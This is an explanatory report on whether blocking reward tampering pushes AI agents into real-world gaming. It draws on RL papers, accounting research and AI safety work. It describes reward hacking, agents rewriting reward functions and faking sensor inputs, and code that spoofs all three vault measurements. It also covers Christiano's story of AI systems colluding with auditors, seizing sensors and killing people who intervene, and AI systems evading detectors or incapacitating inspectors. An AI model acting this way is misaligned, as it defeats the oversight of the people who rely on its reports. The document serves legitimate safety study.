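# Does Blocking Reward Tampering Push AI Systems to Distort the World Instead?

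## Two ways to raise a score without doing the job

Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing what the people who set the score intended. The term comes from reinforcement learning, a way of training AI systems in which a program (the agent) tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and gradually shifts towards actions that bring more reward. The problem can also arise outside AI, such as when a chief executive's bonus depends on reported earnings or a city official's career depends on a pollution reading.

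An agent can raise its score without doing the job by corrupting the measurement, for example by altering the data or interfering with the sensor. It can also leave the measurement accurate and change the world in a way that scores well but doesn't help the designer, or even does damage. Researchers call the first reward tampering. The second has no settled name, so this report uses the term "world distortion". Tighter checks on measurements make tampering harder, but it is less clear whether agents then return to the job or put the same effort into distorting the world, where the harm may be larger and harder to see.

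### How a reward reaches the agent

Everitt and Hutter (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, work with a toy world. An agent moves around a small grid and pushes rocks and diamonds about. The designer wants diamonds, so the reward at each step is the number of diamonds in a goal area minus the number of rocks there. In a physical system a sensor has to record what is in the goal area, and a program, the reward function, has to turn the record into a number. In simplified notation:

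*observation = O(state of the world, condition of the sensor)*

*reward = R(observation, settings of the reward function)*

The agent acts in the same world that contains the sensor and the computer, so its actions may change the state of the world, the condition of the sensor or the settings of the reward function. Any of these changes can raise the reward.

*Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, by Everitt, Kumar and Hutter, describes a small experiment on a version of the grid in which words lying on the floor set the rules and the agent can push the words around. The grid holds more rocks than diamonds, so an agent can earn the most reward by pushing the reward word until rocks earn reward and then gathering rocks. A standard reinforcement learning agent quickly found that plan. The comparison agent judged each future plan by the reward rule in force when it made its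 choice, so it had nothing to gain from rewriting the rule. The standard agent earned more reward but delivered far fewer diamonds. The diamond count is a held-out measure, meaning that it tracks the true outcome and never enters the agent's reward. Without it, the tampering would have looked like good performance.

### What counts as tampering

Everitt and Hutter sort tampering by the part of the process that the agent corrupts.

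The most direct kind of reward tampering is changing the reward function itself. In one version of the grid, two tiles hold the reward weights, which start at plus one for a diamond and minus one for a rock. Standing on a tile flips the sign of its weight. An agent that maximizes reward flips the rock tile so that rocks also earn reward, then fills the goal area with everything it can push. The paper's nearest real example is a bug in some versions of Super Mario that lets a player run arbitrary code by making a particular sequence of moves, and so in principle rewrite the score from inside the game.

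An agent can also leave the reward function alone and corrupt its inputs. A self-driving car might exploit a bug in its GPS receiver to appear to be at the destination without having driven there. In the grid, the agent picks up fake diamonds, which act like pictures taped to the camera lens, then walks to the goal area, where the reward function counts them. If the agent and the reward function share a camera, covering the lens deprives the agent of information it needs, which discourages this kind of tampering. That deterrent disappears if the reward function has its own camera.

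In the remaining kind, the agent influences human feedback. Many systems learn their reward function from this feedback, so a user who notices bad behavior can correct the function by marking the behavior down. That correction fails if the agent can prevent the user from giving feedback or manipulate the user into approving. This kind can overlap with corrupted inputs. In one real case, a simulated robot that had to grasp an object learned to place its hand so that it seemed, to a non-expert watching, to be holding the object. Everitt and Hutter list this under corrupted inputs because the hand's position gave the judge a misleading view, but it also distorted the feedback.

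To block tampering, a designer can either guard the reward process, for instance by isolating or encrypting it, or build an agent that gains nothing from tampering, like the comparison agent in the grid. Everitt and Hutter prefer the second approach because they expect a sufficiently capable agent to get around most guards. They also state that neither approach supplies a good reward function.

### What counts as world distortion

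An agent can do real things in the world, satisfy the reward function as written, and still be useless. Everitt and Hutter call this reward gaming. Their best-known example is an agent trained on a boat-racing game, which found that it could earn more reward by circling through the same few targets and crashing into other boats than by finishing the race. Similarly, if an elevator is rewarded for reducing the time people spend waiting, the optimal elevator picks up passengers promptly and never lets them out. If the reward also counts travel time, the elevator serves the lower floors well but neglects the upper ones when the building is busy. The sensors are accurate in all of these cases, since the boat did hit the targets and the passengers did wait less.

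World distortion is slightly narrower than reward gaming. It means raising a truthfully reported score by real actions that do not serve, or that damage, what the designer wants. Everitt and Hutter allow that corrupted inputs are a special case of gaming, since a reward function that accepts a fake diamond is, in a sense, badly specified. Here, those cases count as tampering rather than world distortion. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has an example of each. A robot that learns to trigger a sensor without completing its task has tampered with an input. A drone rewarded for network coverage distorts the world when it provides real coverage by hovering near its users while its battery drains to a dangerous level.

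Papers classify these hacks differently. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) makes a similar distinction, separating the exploitation of badly specified objectives from direct manipulation of the reward channel (often called "wireheading"). *AI Finds A Way* (2026) instead classifies hacks by how they are fixed. Some require a change in what earns reward, while others require fixing a bug in the training environment, and the paper calls the boundary between them "necessarily fuzzy". This division is sensible for an engineer with a broken training run. It is less useful for studying how gaming shifts after a crackdown on false reports, because a bug in the environment may let an agent either falsify a report or do something real but pointless.

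### The air beside the sensor

One case is hard to classify. An air-quality station draws in air at an inlet, and its reading is used to represent the air of a whole district. Someone sprays water around the station, and the particles near the inlet settle. The instrument still accurately measures the air that enters it, but that air no longer represents the district's.

Everitt and Hutter's formal definition settles the case better than intuition does. They observe that a camera with a picture in front of it still records whatever it faces, but the picture breaks the relationship between the recording and the features of the world that matter for the task. They define input tampering as a change to that relationship beyond its intended range. Spraying fits this definition because the reading used to follow the district's air and now does not. The elevator does not fit, since its record of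 waiting times still means what it meant before.

Chinese regulators drew the line in the same place. The rules on falsified environmental data that took effect in 2016, *环境监测数据弄虚作假行为判定及处理办法*, count as tampering both the dilution of discharges to escape automatic monitoring and any shielding, blocking or spraying that disturbs the sampling port or the "surrounding local environment". A broader State Council regulation on environmental monitoring took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Xinhua's *China unveils regulation on ecological environment monitoring* (2025). In a simpler case, listed on InforMEA, a United Nations portal on environmental law, five defendants obstructed air samplers or told others to do so, and the court treated this as disruption of a computer system.

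By definition, spraying the air beside a sensor is tampering. Like a distortion, though, it can't be detected by checking the instrument, its data log or its transmission line. An inspector has to look at the surroundings or take a measurement somewhere else. The effect also depends on how much air is cleaned. Cleaning the air for ten meters around the station benefits nobody, while cleaning it for two kilometers helps many people breathe better, even though the reading still overstates the district's air quality. This affects how to interpret evidence such as the reports of mist cannons beside Chinese sensors. A shift from doctoring data to spraying inlets is displacement, a rise in one kind of gaming after a crackdown on another, but it is mostly a shift between forms of tampering and only partly a move into the wider world.

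### The same two routes in a company

The closest parallel outside AI is company accounting, where there is far more data. The manager is the agent, and reported earnings are the score. The auditor is a monitor, which here means any check on an agent's reports or actions whose result can change the agent's reward or stop the agent.

Under accrual accounting, a firm records revenue when it makes a sale and most production costs when it sells the goods, regardless of when money changes hands. Earnings can therefore differ from cash flow, and the adjustments that turn cash flow into earnings are called accruals. Many accruals rest on estimates, such as how many customers will fail to pay or whether old stock will sell.

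A manager who needs higher earnings can bias those estimates. *Earnings management through real activities manipulation* (Roychowdhury, 2006) gives the examples of setting aside too little for bad debts and delaying the write-down of an asset that has lost value. This is accrual manipulation, and it has no direct effect on cash. The manager can also change the business itself by offering temporary discounts before the year ends, cutting research or maintenance, or producing more than customers have ordered. Accountants call this real earnings management. It corresponds to world distortion, and overproduction is the clearest example of how a true number can mislead.

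A hypothetical factory has fixed costs of $1,000,000 a year (rent, machines, salaried staff) and a variable cost of $30 per unit. It can sell at most 10,000 units, at $150 each. Accounting rules spread the fixed costs over every unit made, and each unit's share becomes an expense only when that unit is sold.

| | Makes 10,000 units | Makes 20,000 units |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue from 10,000 sales | $1,500,000 | $1,500,000 |
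| Fixed cost per unit made | $100 | $50 |
| Full cost per unit made | $130 | $80 |
| Cost of the 10,000 units sold | $1,300,000 | $800,000 |
| Reported profit | $200,000 | $700,000 |
| Cash spent in the year | $1,300,000 | $1,600,000 |
| Cash flow | $200,000 | −$100,000 |

The factory makes 10,000 units that it cannot sell, which adds $500,000 to its profit and takes $300,000 out of its bank account. Profit rises because half the fixed cost is now counted in the value of the unsold stock. Nothing in the accounts is false, since the stock exists and cost what the books record, and an auditor who counts it will find all of it.

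Suppose that the following year the factory makes nothing and sells the 10,000 stored units. Revenue is again $1,500,000. Subtracting $800,000 for the stock and the full $1,000,000 in fixed costs for that year leaves a loss of $300,000. Profit over the two years is $400,000, the same as honest production would have earned. On these figures, the manager has moved profit from the second year to the first, and the firm loses only what it pays to store and finance the stock, unless the goods spoil or demand falls. The damage could be slight or ruinous, and we can't tell which just from knowing that the factory overproduced.

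The parallel with AI is loose in two places. First, accrual manipulation need not involve a lie. *The impact of abnormal real earnings management to meet earnings* defines it as the use of discretion that accounting principles allow, which makes it milder than hacking a reward function. Second, the definition of real earnings manipulation in companies depends on motive. Roychowdhury accepts that discounts and spending cuts can sometimes be the right decision, and counts them as manipulation only when managers go further than is normal for their situation in order to hit a target. Researchers cannot observe that motive and have to infer it from unusual costs and cash flows. For a trained AI system, the definition depends only on the designer's purpose, not on any motive the agent may have.

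### Three claims and three views

Suppose a monitor checks reports more strictly while the pressure to score well stays the same. The worry about displacement then consists of three claims, any of which could be true without the others.

Gaming has moved from tampering to world distortion, at least in part, if there is more distortion than there would have been under the looser monitor. A rise in distortion after a reform does not show this if the pressure to hit targets rose in the same years. The usual test is the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which tightened the checks on American company accounts in 2002.

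Blocking tampering can reduce total harm even if the distortion that replaces it does more harm per case. If a stricter monitor prevents ten cases of tampering but adds three of distortion, total harm rises only if each distortion does more than about 3.3 times the damage of each act of tampering.

Roychowdhury's account of managers' incentives gives some support to the claim that distortion is harder to detect. Roychowdhury argues that accrual manipulation is more likely to draw the attention of auditors and regulators than decisions about prices and production, and an earlier study of American enforcement actions over inflated earnings listed none that began with such decisions. But the lack of cases may not mean that regulators failed to notice, because overproduction is legal and a regulator who saw it might still bring no case. In the factory example, anyone who reads the cash flow figure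 can see that something is wrong.

On the displacement view, an agent under steady pressure to score highly will use any route that remains open, so blocking it from tampering with the report shifts its effort to distorting the world. Others expect tighter monitoring to reduce gaming overall, because the remaining routes are harder and doing the job becomes more attractive by comparison. The last group thinks the reward matters more than the monitor, and that the amount of gaming by any route depends mainly on how much the agent values a higher score and how closely the score follows what the designer wants.

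## The view that gaming moves from the report into the world

If a firm is $10 million short of its earnings target, it will still be $10 million short after a stricter auditor arrives. According to the displacement view, the manager still has that gap to close, so the gaming moves from the report into the world. A small model makes this reasoning exact and shows how much it depends on the kind of pressure.

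### Two routes to one target

Suppose an agent must close a gap of G points between the score it has and the score it needs. It gets t of those points by tampering and d by world distortion, so t + d = G. Each route becomes more expensive as the agent leans on it, since a small bias in an estimate is easy to defend and a large one is not. A simple cost with this property is

*cost to the agent = a·t²/2 + c·d²/2*

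where a and c set how quickly each route becomes expensive. A stricter monitor of reports raises a.

One more point of tampering costs the agent a·t, and one more point of distortion costs c·d. If either were cheaper, the agent would save by moving a point across, so it settles where a·t = c·d. Combining this with t + d = G gives

*t = Gc/(a + c)*

*d = Ga/(a + c)*

If the gap is 10 points, with a = 1 and c = 4, the agent gets 8 points from tampering, which is easier, and 2 from distortion. If tighter monitoring raises a to 4, it gets 5 points from each. If tampering becomes impossible, it gets all 10 points from distortion, five times as many as at the start.

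In this model, total gaming never falls, because each point of tampering that the monitor prevents is replaced by a point of distortion. Total harm therefore rises whenever a point of distortion does more damage than a point of tampering. The agent's own loss from gaming also rises, from 40 to 100 and then to 200. If missing the target meant a loss of only 150, the agent would give up once tampering became impossible, and would then distort nothing. The model also leaves out honest work as a way of closing the gap, and critics of the displacement view think this omission is decisive.

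The answer changes if there is no target and the agent earns b for every point, however it gets the point. The agent then uses each route until one more point costs b, which gives t = b/a and d = b/c. With b = 8, the agent starts from the same t = 8 and d = 2 as before, but tighter monitoring now reduces t and leaves d at 2, because d does not depend on the monitor's strictness, a.

| Monitoring of reports | Target of 10 points | Reward of 8 per point |
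|---|---|---|
| Loose (a = 1) | 8 tampering, 2 distortion | 8 tampering, 2 distortion |
| Strict (a = 4) | 5 tampering, 5 distortion | 2 tampering, 2 distortion |
| Tampering impossible | 0 tampering, 10 distortion | 0 tampering, 2 distortion |

So displacement requires something that links an agent's two ways to cheat. A fixed target does this, and many real scores have one. A firm tries to match analysts' forecasts, a city tries to stay under a pollution limit, and a coding agent may earn its reward only if a program passes every test. An agent that earns more for every extra point, like the one in the boat race, has no fixed target.

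The two routes are also linked if they use the same staff, hours or computation, because whatever the agent stops using for tampering becomes available for distortion. Finally, the monitoring itself might raise b, the value of a point. It is not obvious why it would, and the best-known explanation comes from accounting.

### A credible number is worth more

Ralf Ewert and Alfred Wagenhofer gave that explanation in a 2005 paper, *Economic effects of tightening accounting standards to restrict earnings management*. In their model, a manager wants a high share price and can manipulate either the accounts or the business. Rational investors know that managers inflate earnings but can't tell by how much in a given firm, so they respond cautiously to an extra dollar of reported profit.

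Tighter accounting standards leave less room for inflating the accounts. As intended, reported earnings then track the firm's real condition more closely. Investors find the earnings more believable and respond more strongly to each dollar, so b rises in the notation above. But a manager who adds a dollar to this year's earnings by cutting research now gets a larger rise in the share price, so the manager cuts more research.

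How much this matters depends on the size of the rise. Suppose strict monitoring raises a from 1 to 4 and the added credibility raises b from 8 to 10. Distortion rises from 2 to 2.5, but tampering falls from 8 to 2.5, so total gaming halves. Total gaming would stay the same only if b reached 20, and better standards seem unlikely to make investors two and a half times as responsive.

*Modeling the Effect of Tightening Accounting Standards on Earnings Management*, a follow-up to the 2005 paper, drops the assumption that the uncertain quantities follow particular probability distributions and changes how real manipulation affects the firm's value. Tighter standards still raise the expected amount of real manipulation, but they lower accounting manipulation and the overall amount. The theory therefore supports the claim that some gaming moves from the report into the world, but gives no general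 reason to expect more gaming in total.

The stronger argument for worrying is that each act of real manipulation tends to do more lasting damage than a biased report. Ewert and Wagenhofer (2011), in *Earnings Management, Conservatism, and Earnings Quality*, point out that biased accounts usually reverse in later years, whereas real manipulation usually lowers the firm's total cash flow and so does not fully reverse. The overproducing factory was a mild case, because the goods could still be sold a year later. A firm that abandons a promising drug may never get it back. Ewert and Wagenhofer add that accounting standards often cannot prevent real manipulation, because they can't distinguish a normal transaction from one that a manager made only to change reported earnings.

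### When a strict monitor weakens a broader one

Stricter checks can also backfire even when no one changes how the business operates. *Effects of Increasing Enforcement on Firm Value and Financial Reporting Quality* (Ewert and Wagenhofer, 2016) models a manager who earns a bonus for high reported earnings, an auditor who reviews the report, and a public enforcer who may investigate after publication. The accounting system can mistakenly record the firm's performance as better or worse than it was. The auditor can find out how the firm actually performed, and so can correct these mistakes as well as manipulation. The enforcer can find out only what the accounting system originally recorded, so it can detect manipulation but not the system's mistakes.

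Strengthening weak enforcement makes the auditor work harder, because the auditor may now be penalized for missing manipulation. It also deters the manager from manipulating. Beyond a certain point, somewhere above a 50% chance of detection, so little manipulation is left that the auditor cuts back. With perfect enforcement, the manager stops manipulating and the auditor stops looking, so nobody catches honest mistakes.

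Some manipulation in this model makes the report more accurate. In one of the paper's numerical examples, the firm does well 90% of the time and the accounting system misreads one outcome in five. The system therefore records 26% of all years as bad, made up of 18% that were good and 8% that were bad. About 69% of the bad readings are mistakes, so a manager who inflates one is usually correcting an error. In this example, every increase in enforcement makes published reports less accurate.

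The firm is still always worth more under perfect enforcement than under none, although the best level is generally somewhere in between. The published version, *Effects of Increasing Enforcement on Financial Reporting Quality and Audit Quality* (Ewert and Wagenhofer, 2019), also finds that stronger enforcement always reduces earnings management but can make the reports better or worse.

The manager in this model can manipulate only the accounts, so the model cannot show gaming moving into the world. It does give a reason to worry about coverage, the share of the routes to a high score that a monitor inspects, because a narrow check can become so effective that a broader one declines. A 2012 model by Königsgruber, which Ewert and Wagenhofer discuss, comes closer to showing real effects. In that model, more effective enforcement always improves the reports, but it may deter managers from investing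 in worthwhile projects.

### What nobody measures

In AI, the most explicit argument for displacement relies on a shared budget. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply to AI agents a result that Holmström and Milgrom proved for human employees in 1991. They start from five axioms and say that no alignment researcher should find any of them deniable:

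1. The quality of the agent's work has at least two dimensions.
2. The evaluation covers fewer dimensions than the work has.
3. The agent responds to the evaluation.
4. The agent has a limited amount of effort to divide among the dimensions.
5. Giving the agent more tools multiplies the dimensions, because tools interact and each interaction can go right or wrong.

The main proposition needs only the first four. Each dimension has a true weight w, which is its value to the designer, and each measured dimension also has a reward weight r. The agent behaves as if it were maximizing quality with these effective weights:

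*measured dimension: λr + (1 − λ)w*

*unmeasured dimension: (1 − λ)w*

Here λ, a number between 0 and 1, measures how much the evaluation, rather than the designer's real purpose, drives the agent's behavior. Unmeasured dimensions always have the lowest effective weight relative to their true weight. Because effort has diminishing returns and the budget is fixed, the agent puts less effort into these dimensions than the designer would choose, so the work is worth less to the designer than it could be.

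A hypothetical coding agent shows what this means for monitoring. Its designer wants code that is fast, readable and secure, and values these qualities equally, so each has a true weight of 1. A quality the designer measures gets a reward weight of 2, and λ is 0.5, so the effective weight is 1.5 for a measured quality and 0.5 for an unmeasured one. If each quality is the square root of the effort spent on it, the agent does best by dividing its effort in proportion to the squares of the effective weights.

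| What the designer measures | Speed | Readability | Security | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed only | 81.8% | 9.1% | 9.1% | 1.51 |
| Speed and readability | 47.4% | 47.4% | 5.3% | 1.61 |
| Ideal division of effort | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 1.73 |

When the designer starts to measure readability, the agent's effort on security falls from 9.1% to 5.3%. Although nobody relaxed the security requirements, the agent now puts some of that effort into readability. This is a clear case of displacement. But the code as a whole is worth more to the designer than before (last column), because the gain in readability outweighs the losses in speed and security.

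That ordering reverses if the neglected quality matters enough. If security has a true weight of 3, measuring readability lowers the total value from 2.98 to 2.89. The break-even weight with these numbers is about 2. A designer who adds an easy measurement but leaves out something twice as important can end up worse off.

The same example shows a gap in the paper's argument about tools. If every pair of tools interacts, 10 tools create at least 55 dimensions of quality and 40 tools create at least 820. An evaluation that covers five dimensions per tool would cover 50 of 55 in the first case and 200 of 820 in the second. Wang and Huang prove that coverage shrinks towards zero unless spending on evaluation grows as fast as the number of pairs. They then infer that distortion must grow, reasoning that it always rises as coverage falls. Their main proposition doesn't establish that, and the coding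 agent with the weight of 3 is a counterexample because its loss grew when coverage rose.

They also consider an obvious objection, that one evaluator could judge the agent's whole performance and so cover every dimension at once. They reply that a single score gives the agent feedback in only one dimension. This reply is weak because the designer's own objective in the model is a single number, the weighted sum of all the qualities, and an agent rewarded with exactly that number would have no reason to neglect any of them. The difficulty is building an evaluator whose score responds to everything that matters, which is impossible under the axiom about coverage.

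Wang and Huang accept some limits to their argument. Effort on a measured quality may also improve an unmeasured one, as when careful reasoning makes an answer both more accurate and more coherent, so the unmeasured quality is neglected less. They also exempt cases where evaluation covers everything. They think this is possible in formal verification, where a computer checks a proof that a program meets its specification.

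They propose a distortion index, the effective weight of a dimension divided by its true weight, which a developer could estimate before releasing a system. Whether a dimension gets too little effort depends on how its index compares with those of the other dimensions, so they are wrong to state that a measured dimension with an index below 1 gets too little. If the coding agent's reward weights for speed and readability were 0.9, each would have an index of 0.95, yet each would get about 44% of the effort, well above the ideal third, because the index for security is only 0.5.

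The software library *reward-lens* (2026) implements the idea with a simpler formula. A developer lists the qualities that matter and tags each test with the qualities it targets, and the tool flags the qualities with the least coverage. If no test targets honesty, honesty gets the maximum distortion score. This is a sensible checklist, but it applies the theory without testing it.

### From neglect to damage

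Even where the theorem holds, it doesn't fully support the displacement view. Effort in the theorem can't be negative, so the worst an agent can do to an unmeasured quality is ignore it. The displacement view also covers agents that do active damage, such as a manager who cancels research or a boat that rams its rivals for points.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021) describes how an agent can actively damage the world. People care about various attributes of the world, but the agent's objective, the proxy, includes only some of them. As long as an attribute outside the proxy is above its minimum, the agent can take resources from it to raise an attribute inside the proxy. So whenever the optimization converges, every attribute outside the proxy ends at its minimum. If those minimums are low enough, optimizing the proxy leaves people worse off than not optimizing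 at all.

This conclusion is much harsher than Wang and Huang's, but under it monitoring contributes less to the harm. Adding another attribute to the proxy can't push those still left out any lower at the end point, because they were going to their minimum anyway. The damage comes from strong optimization of an incomplete objective, whether or not anyone has tightened a check. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) extends the framework to an agent trained to care about all the attributes that people care about, and finds conditions under which even this agent's objective can be partly or fully catastrophic.

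### Patches, and larger deceptions

*Nearest unblocked strategy* describes a related idea from AI safety research. If a designer adds a penalty to rule out an AI system's preferred bad plan, the next-best plan may be the most similar one that avoids the penalty. This supports the general claim that blocking one kind of gaming leads to another, but it makes a shift from tampering to distorting the world look less likely, because the plan most similar to falsifying a report is usually another way of falsifying it. For example, officials who can no longer edit an air-quality log might be more likely to spray water at the monitor's inlet than to close a factory for the week.

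*Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) provides some evidence of this pattern. Its experiment simulates a society that closes loopholes as a language model exploits them, and it ran for 100 rounds in each of five environments. The best scores leveled off early, but the model kept finding loopholes. In the environments based on drug patents and credit cards, it adapted the old exploit to the wording of each patch while keeping its structure. Many patches had banned the visible form of an exploit but not its mechanism. The exploits became subtler, which supports the claim about detection. However, the experiment tracked movement from one loophole to another and did not compare false reports with real actions.

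Wang and Huang suggest that capable agents will move in the opposite direction, from the world back to the evaluation. In their "Goodhart regime", the agent takes the evaluation as given and shifts its effort towards whatever gets measured. In their "Campbell regime", it also puts some effort into making the evaluation less effective, for example by producing work that is harder to assess. This is closer to tampering than to distortion, because it weakens the link between the score and what the score should track.

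The reasoning again depends on diminishing returns. An agent with few resources gains most by putting all of them into its work. As its resources grow, each extra unit of work adds less to the score, and past some threshold the agent gains more by degrading the evaluator than by working. Just past that threshold, a more capable agent might serve the designer worse than a less capable one, which Wang and Huang call a capability trap. They present all this as conjecture. The argument assumes that evaluation covers less as agents become more capable, and they have not shown in general that there is only one such threshold. If they are right, a monitor that stops an agent from tampering may do so only until the agent can defeat it.

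Paul Christiano, who helped invent the standard method of training language models on human feedback, imagined something similar in a 2021 short story. In the story, AI systems run factories, investments and defense, and people can no longer follow the details, so they judge the systems by results. The early failures are crude. An automated financial adviser puts a client's money into a Ponzi scheme. A factory colludes with its auditors to produce an excellent quarterly report that doesn't correspond to any revenue. In a war game, drones let the enemy take a city and corrupt the communications to make everything look fine.

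People fix each of these problems sensibly. They penalize systems heavily for fraud discovered later, audit the auditors, and add satellites and hundreds of cameras. The fixes work for a long time, and life gets better by every measure people have. But the systems have learned to avoid only the problems that someone will eventually report. In the end they take over the sensors and data centers, fill the records with good news forever, and stop or kill anyone who tries to intervene.

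People often cite Christiano's story when they worry that better oversight leads to larger deceptions, and it does describe that. It only partly fits the displacement view. The early frauds and the final seizure of the sensors are both tampering, although by the end protecting the false report requires enormous violence in the real world. In between, the economy fills with factories that mostly make parts for other factories. This looks more like distortion, but Christiano leaves it unclear how much harm it does. Christiano also did not offer the story as a forecast. It assumes that alignment is harder and society more competent than Christiano expected, and Christiano placed it at roughly the 10th to 20th percentile on each count.

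Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, summarizes a more recent interview, from November, in which Christiano says he expects fixing reward hacks and building better graders to help for the next few generations of models. But he thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control.

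## The view that tighter monitoring mostly reduces gaming

Instead of distorting the world, an agent that can no longer tamper can either do the job or give up on the target. People who expect tighter monitoring to reduce gaming think most agents will do one or the other. They can also point to crime, where researchers have measured displacement for decades and have usually found less of it than critics of crime prevention predict.

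### When the target stops being worth it

In the two-route model, the agent closes a gap of G points with the cheapest mix of tampering and distortion, which costs it

*G²ac / (2(a + c))*

where stricter monitoring of reports raises a but not c. An agent that gains less than this from reaching the target does better by missing it. With the same gap of 10 points and c = 4 as before, the outcome depends on what the target is worth.

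| Monitoring of reports | Cost of closing the gap | Target worth 60 | Target worth 250 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loose (a = 1) | 40 | 8 tampering, 2 distortion | 8 tampering, 2 distortion |
| Strict (a = 4) | 100 | No gaming | 5 tampering, 5 distortion |
| Tampering impossible | 200 | No gaming | 0 tampering, 10 distortion |

Strict monitoring of reports ends both tampering and distortion when 60 is at stake, but when 250 is at stake, the agent continues and eventually gets all 10 points from distortion.

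The agent with 60 at stake gives up abruptly once a passes about 1.7. Just before that, it gets 3 points from distortion, up from 2. A regulator who tightened the rules only that far would see more distortion than before and might conclude that the reform had backfired, even though slightly stricter rules would have ended the gaming.

But checks on reports can't deter every agent. Closing the whole gap by distortion costs cG²/2, or 200 here, and checks on reports don't raise that cost. An agent with more than 200 at stake will keep gaming until distortion itself becomes harder.

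Real agents also fall short by different amounts. Suppose 100 agents each value the target at 60, and their gaps range evenly from 0 to 20 points.

| Monitoring of reports | Agents that game | Total points from tampering | Total points from distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 61 | 300 | 75 |
| Strict | 39 | 75 | 75 |
| Tampering impossible | 27 | 0 | 75 |

As monitoring tightens, agents far short of the target give up and agents just short of it switch to distortion. Here the two effects cancel exactly, so total distortion stays the same even though many agents distort more. This result depends on the agents' distances from the target being evenly spread. If most agents are just short of the target, few give up and total distortion rises.

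Deterrence may be weaker for AI systems, because they can easily search for new ways to game their reward. A manager who games the accounts risks losing their career and perhaps being prosecuted. For a system in training, the main obstacle is having to stumble on a new route before reward can reinforce it, and over thousands of attempts it will find many. The language model in the simulated society, for example, kept finding loopholes despite the patches. In the mathematical model, easy search means a low c. If c is 1, closing the gap by distortion alone uses up 50, so no check on reports will deter the agent when 60 is at stake.

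### Honest work as a third route

Suppose the agent can also earn e points by doing the job, at a cost of k·e²/2. The marginal cost of a point must again be the same for every route, so the agent divides the gap in proportion to 1/a, 1/c and 1/k. With c = 4 and k = 1, a gap of 10 points divides as follows (rounded).

| Monitoring of reports | Tampering | Distortion | Honest work |
|---|---|---|---|
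| Loose (a = 1) | 4.4 | 1.1 | 4.4 |
| Strict (a = 4) | 1.7 | 1.7 | 6.7 |
| Tampering impossible | 0 | 2 | 8 |

Blocking tampering still causes displacement, since distortion nearly doubles. But of the 4.4 points the agent used to get from tampering, only 0.9 move to distortion, while 3.6 move to honest work. Even without counting the value of the extra work, blocking tampering would do more harm than good only if a point of distortion did over five times the damage of a point of tampering.

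Honest work also affects whether the agent gives up. With 60 at stake and tampering impossible, an agent with no honest route gives up and distorts nothing. If it can do the job honestly, closing the gap takes only 40, less than the 60 at stake, so it continues, with 2 points of distortion and 8 points of real work. Most designers would accept that trade, but making the job easier can bring back some distortion that deterrence had removed.

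All this assumes that the agent can do the job. If k is 100, honest points take so much effort that blocking tampering raises distortion from 2 to 9.6, almost as high as if there were no honest route. A coding agent that has to pass two contradictory tests has no honest route at all, and a sales manager whose quota exceeds what the market will buy is not much better off. So the same monitor can push a capable agent towards doing the job and a less capable one towards distortion. This is a serious problem in AI because designers often want systems to attempt tasks near the limit of their ability.

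### Enough sensors to make deception the harder task

A designer can also make tampering less attractive by measuring the same outcome in many ways. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a hypothetical AI system that protects a diamond in a vault. The system predicts what a camera would show after each of many possible sequences of actions, then carries out one whose predicted result looks good to people. Many of the sequences are too complicated for people to follow. One might stop a thief and another might replace the diamond with a fake, but both would look fine on camera.

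As one remedy, Christiano and colleagues consider installing many cameras that watch one another, so that the system would struggle to tamper with all of them at once. One could go further and argue that, with enough varied sensors, faking a safe diamond would become harder than keeping the diamond safe, though they do not make that claim. For example, suppose that protecting the diamond takes the system 20 units of effort and fooling each sensor takes 3. Tampering takes much less effort than protecting the diamond when there is one sensor, but with seven sensors it takes 21 units, so the system does better by protecting the diamond.

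Mistakes make tampering even riskier. If the system has a 90% chance of fooling any one sensor, and its failures are independent, its chance of fooling ten sensors is only about 35%. A single reading that doesn't match the others can then reveal the tampering.

The arithmetic fails if the sensors share a weakness. If every camera feeds into one recorder, and the system can corrupt the recorder for 10 units, adding more cameras gives no extra protection, so the variety of sensors matters more than their number. What the sensors measure also matters. Ten cameras pointed at the diamond make tampering harder, but they don't stop the system from protecting the diamond in destructive ways, such as locking the staff inside the building.

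*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) reports the first experiments on using several measurements to catch tampering. In one of its four datasets, the vault is a short computer program. Three measurements record the hardness of its hardest object, the shine of its shiniest object, and whether its printed contents include a diamond. In one example, the code replaces the diamond with an equally hard rock and rewrites the functions that report the shine and the contents, so all three measurements wrongly indicate that the diamond is safe.

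Roger and colleagues gave a language model simple examples in which the measurements were reliable, along with harder examples in which they might not be, without telling it which of the harder ones involved tampering. Four techniques separated real diamonds from fake ones much better than simple baselines did. Some techniques also worked on stories about AI systems that had to reach a profit target and sometimes planned to deceive the auditor. But no technique beat the simplest baselines at judging whether computer code was correct, the dataset closest to a practical problem. That dataset contained no cases where a failed attempt at tampering left strong evidence, and the researchers were unsure whether this explained the poor results. They also used fixed examples, so no agent could learn to evade the detectors.

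Christiano and colleagues fear that very capable systems will learn to evade detection. They think installing many independent sensors is sensible but are unwilling to rely on it, because it may fail when a sophisticated system carries out complex plans. They also think people would be in a dangerous and unstable position if they had to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from the AI guarding it. Sending someone to look inside the vault may not help either, because in their worst case the system incapacitates the inspector and writes the inspection report itself.

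Hiding some of the sensors might not solve the problem. *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals*, by the Alignment Research Center, which devised the vault scenario, points out that a capable system might notice the hidden sensors or work out their likely positions from what the designers did in the past. It could then tamper with any it found.

The same post considers experiments that people might run afterwards to expose tampering. A system that proposes such an experiment could use it to create false signs of tampering, so people might trust only short experiments, which leave less room for deception. But suppose that tampering that took the system 10N + 100 steps takes N steps to expose. People can then expose 200 steps of tampering in 10 steps, but they need 100 steps to expose 1,100. If only short experiments are trusted, the more thorough tampering therefore looks safer. The Alignment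 Research Center presents these as possible failures, not likely ones, and accepts that extra sensors and experiments may work in practice.

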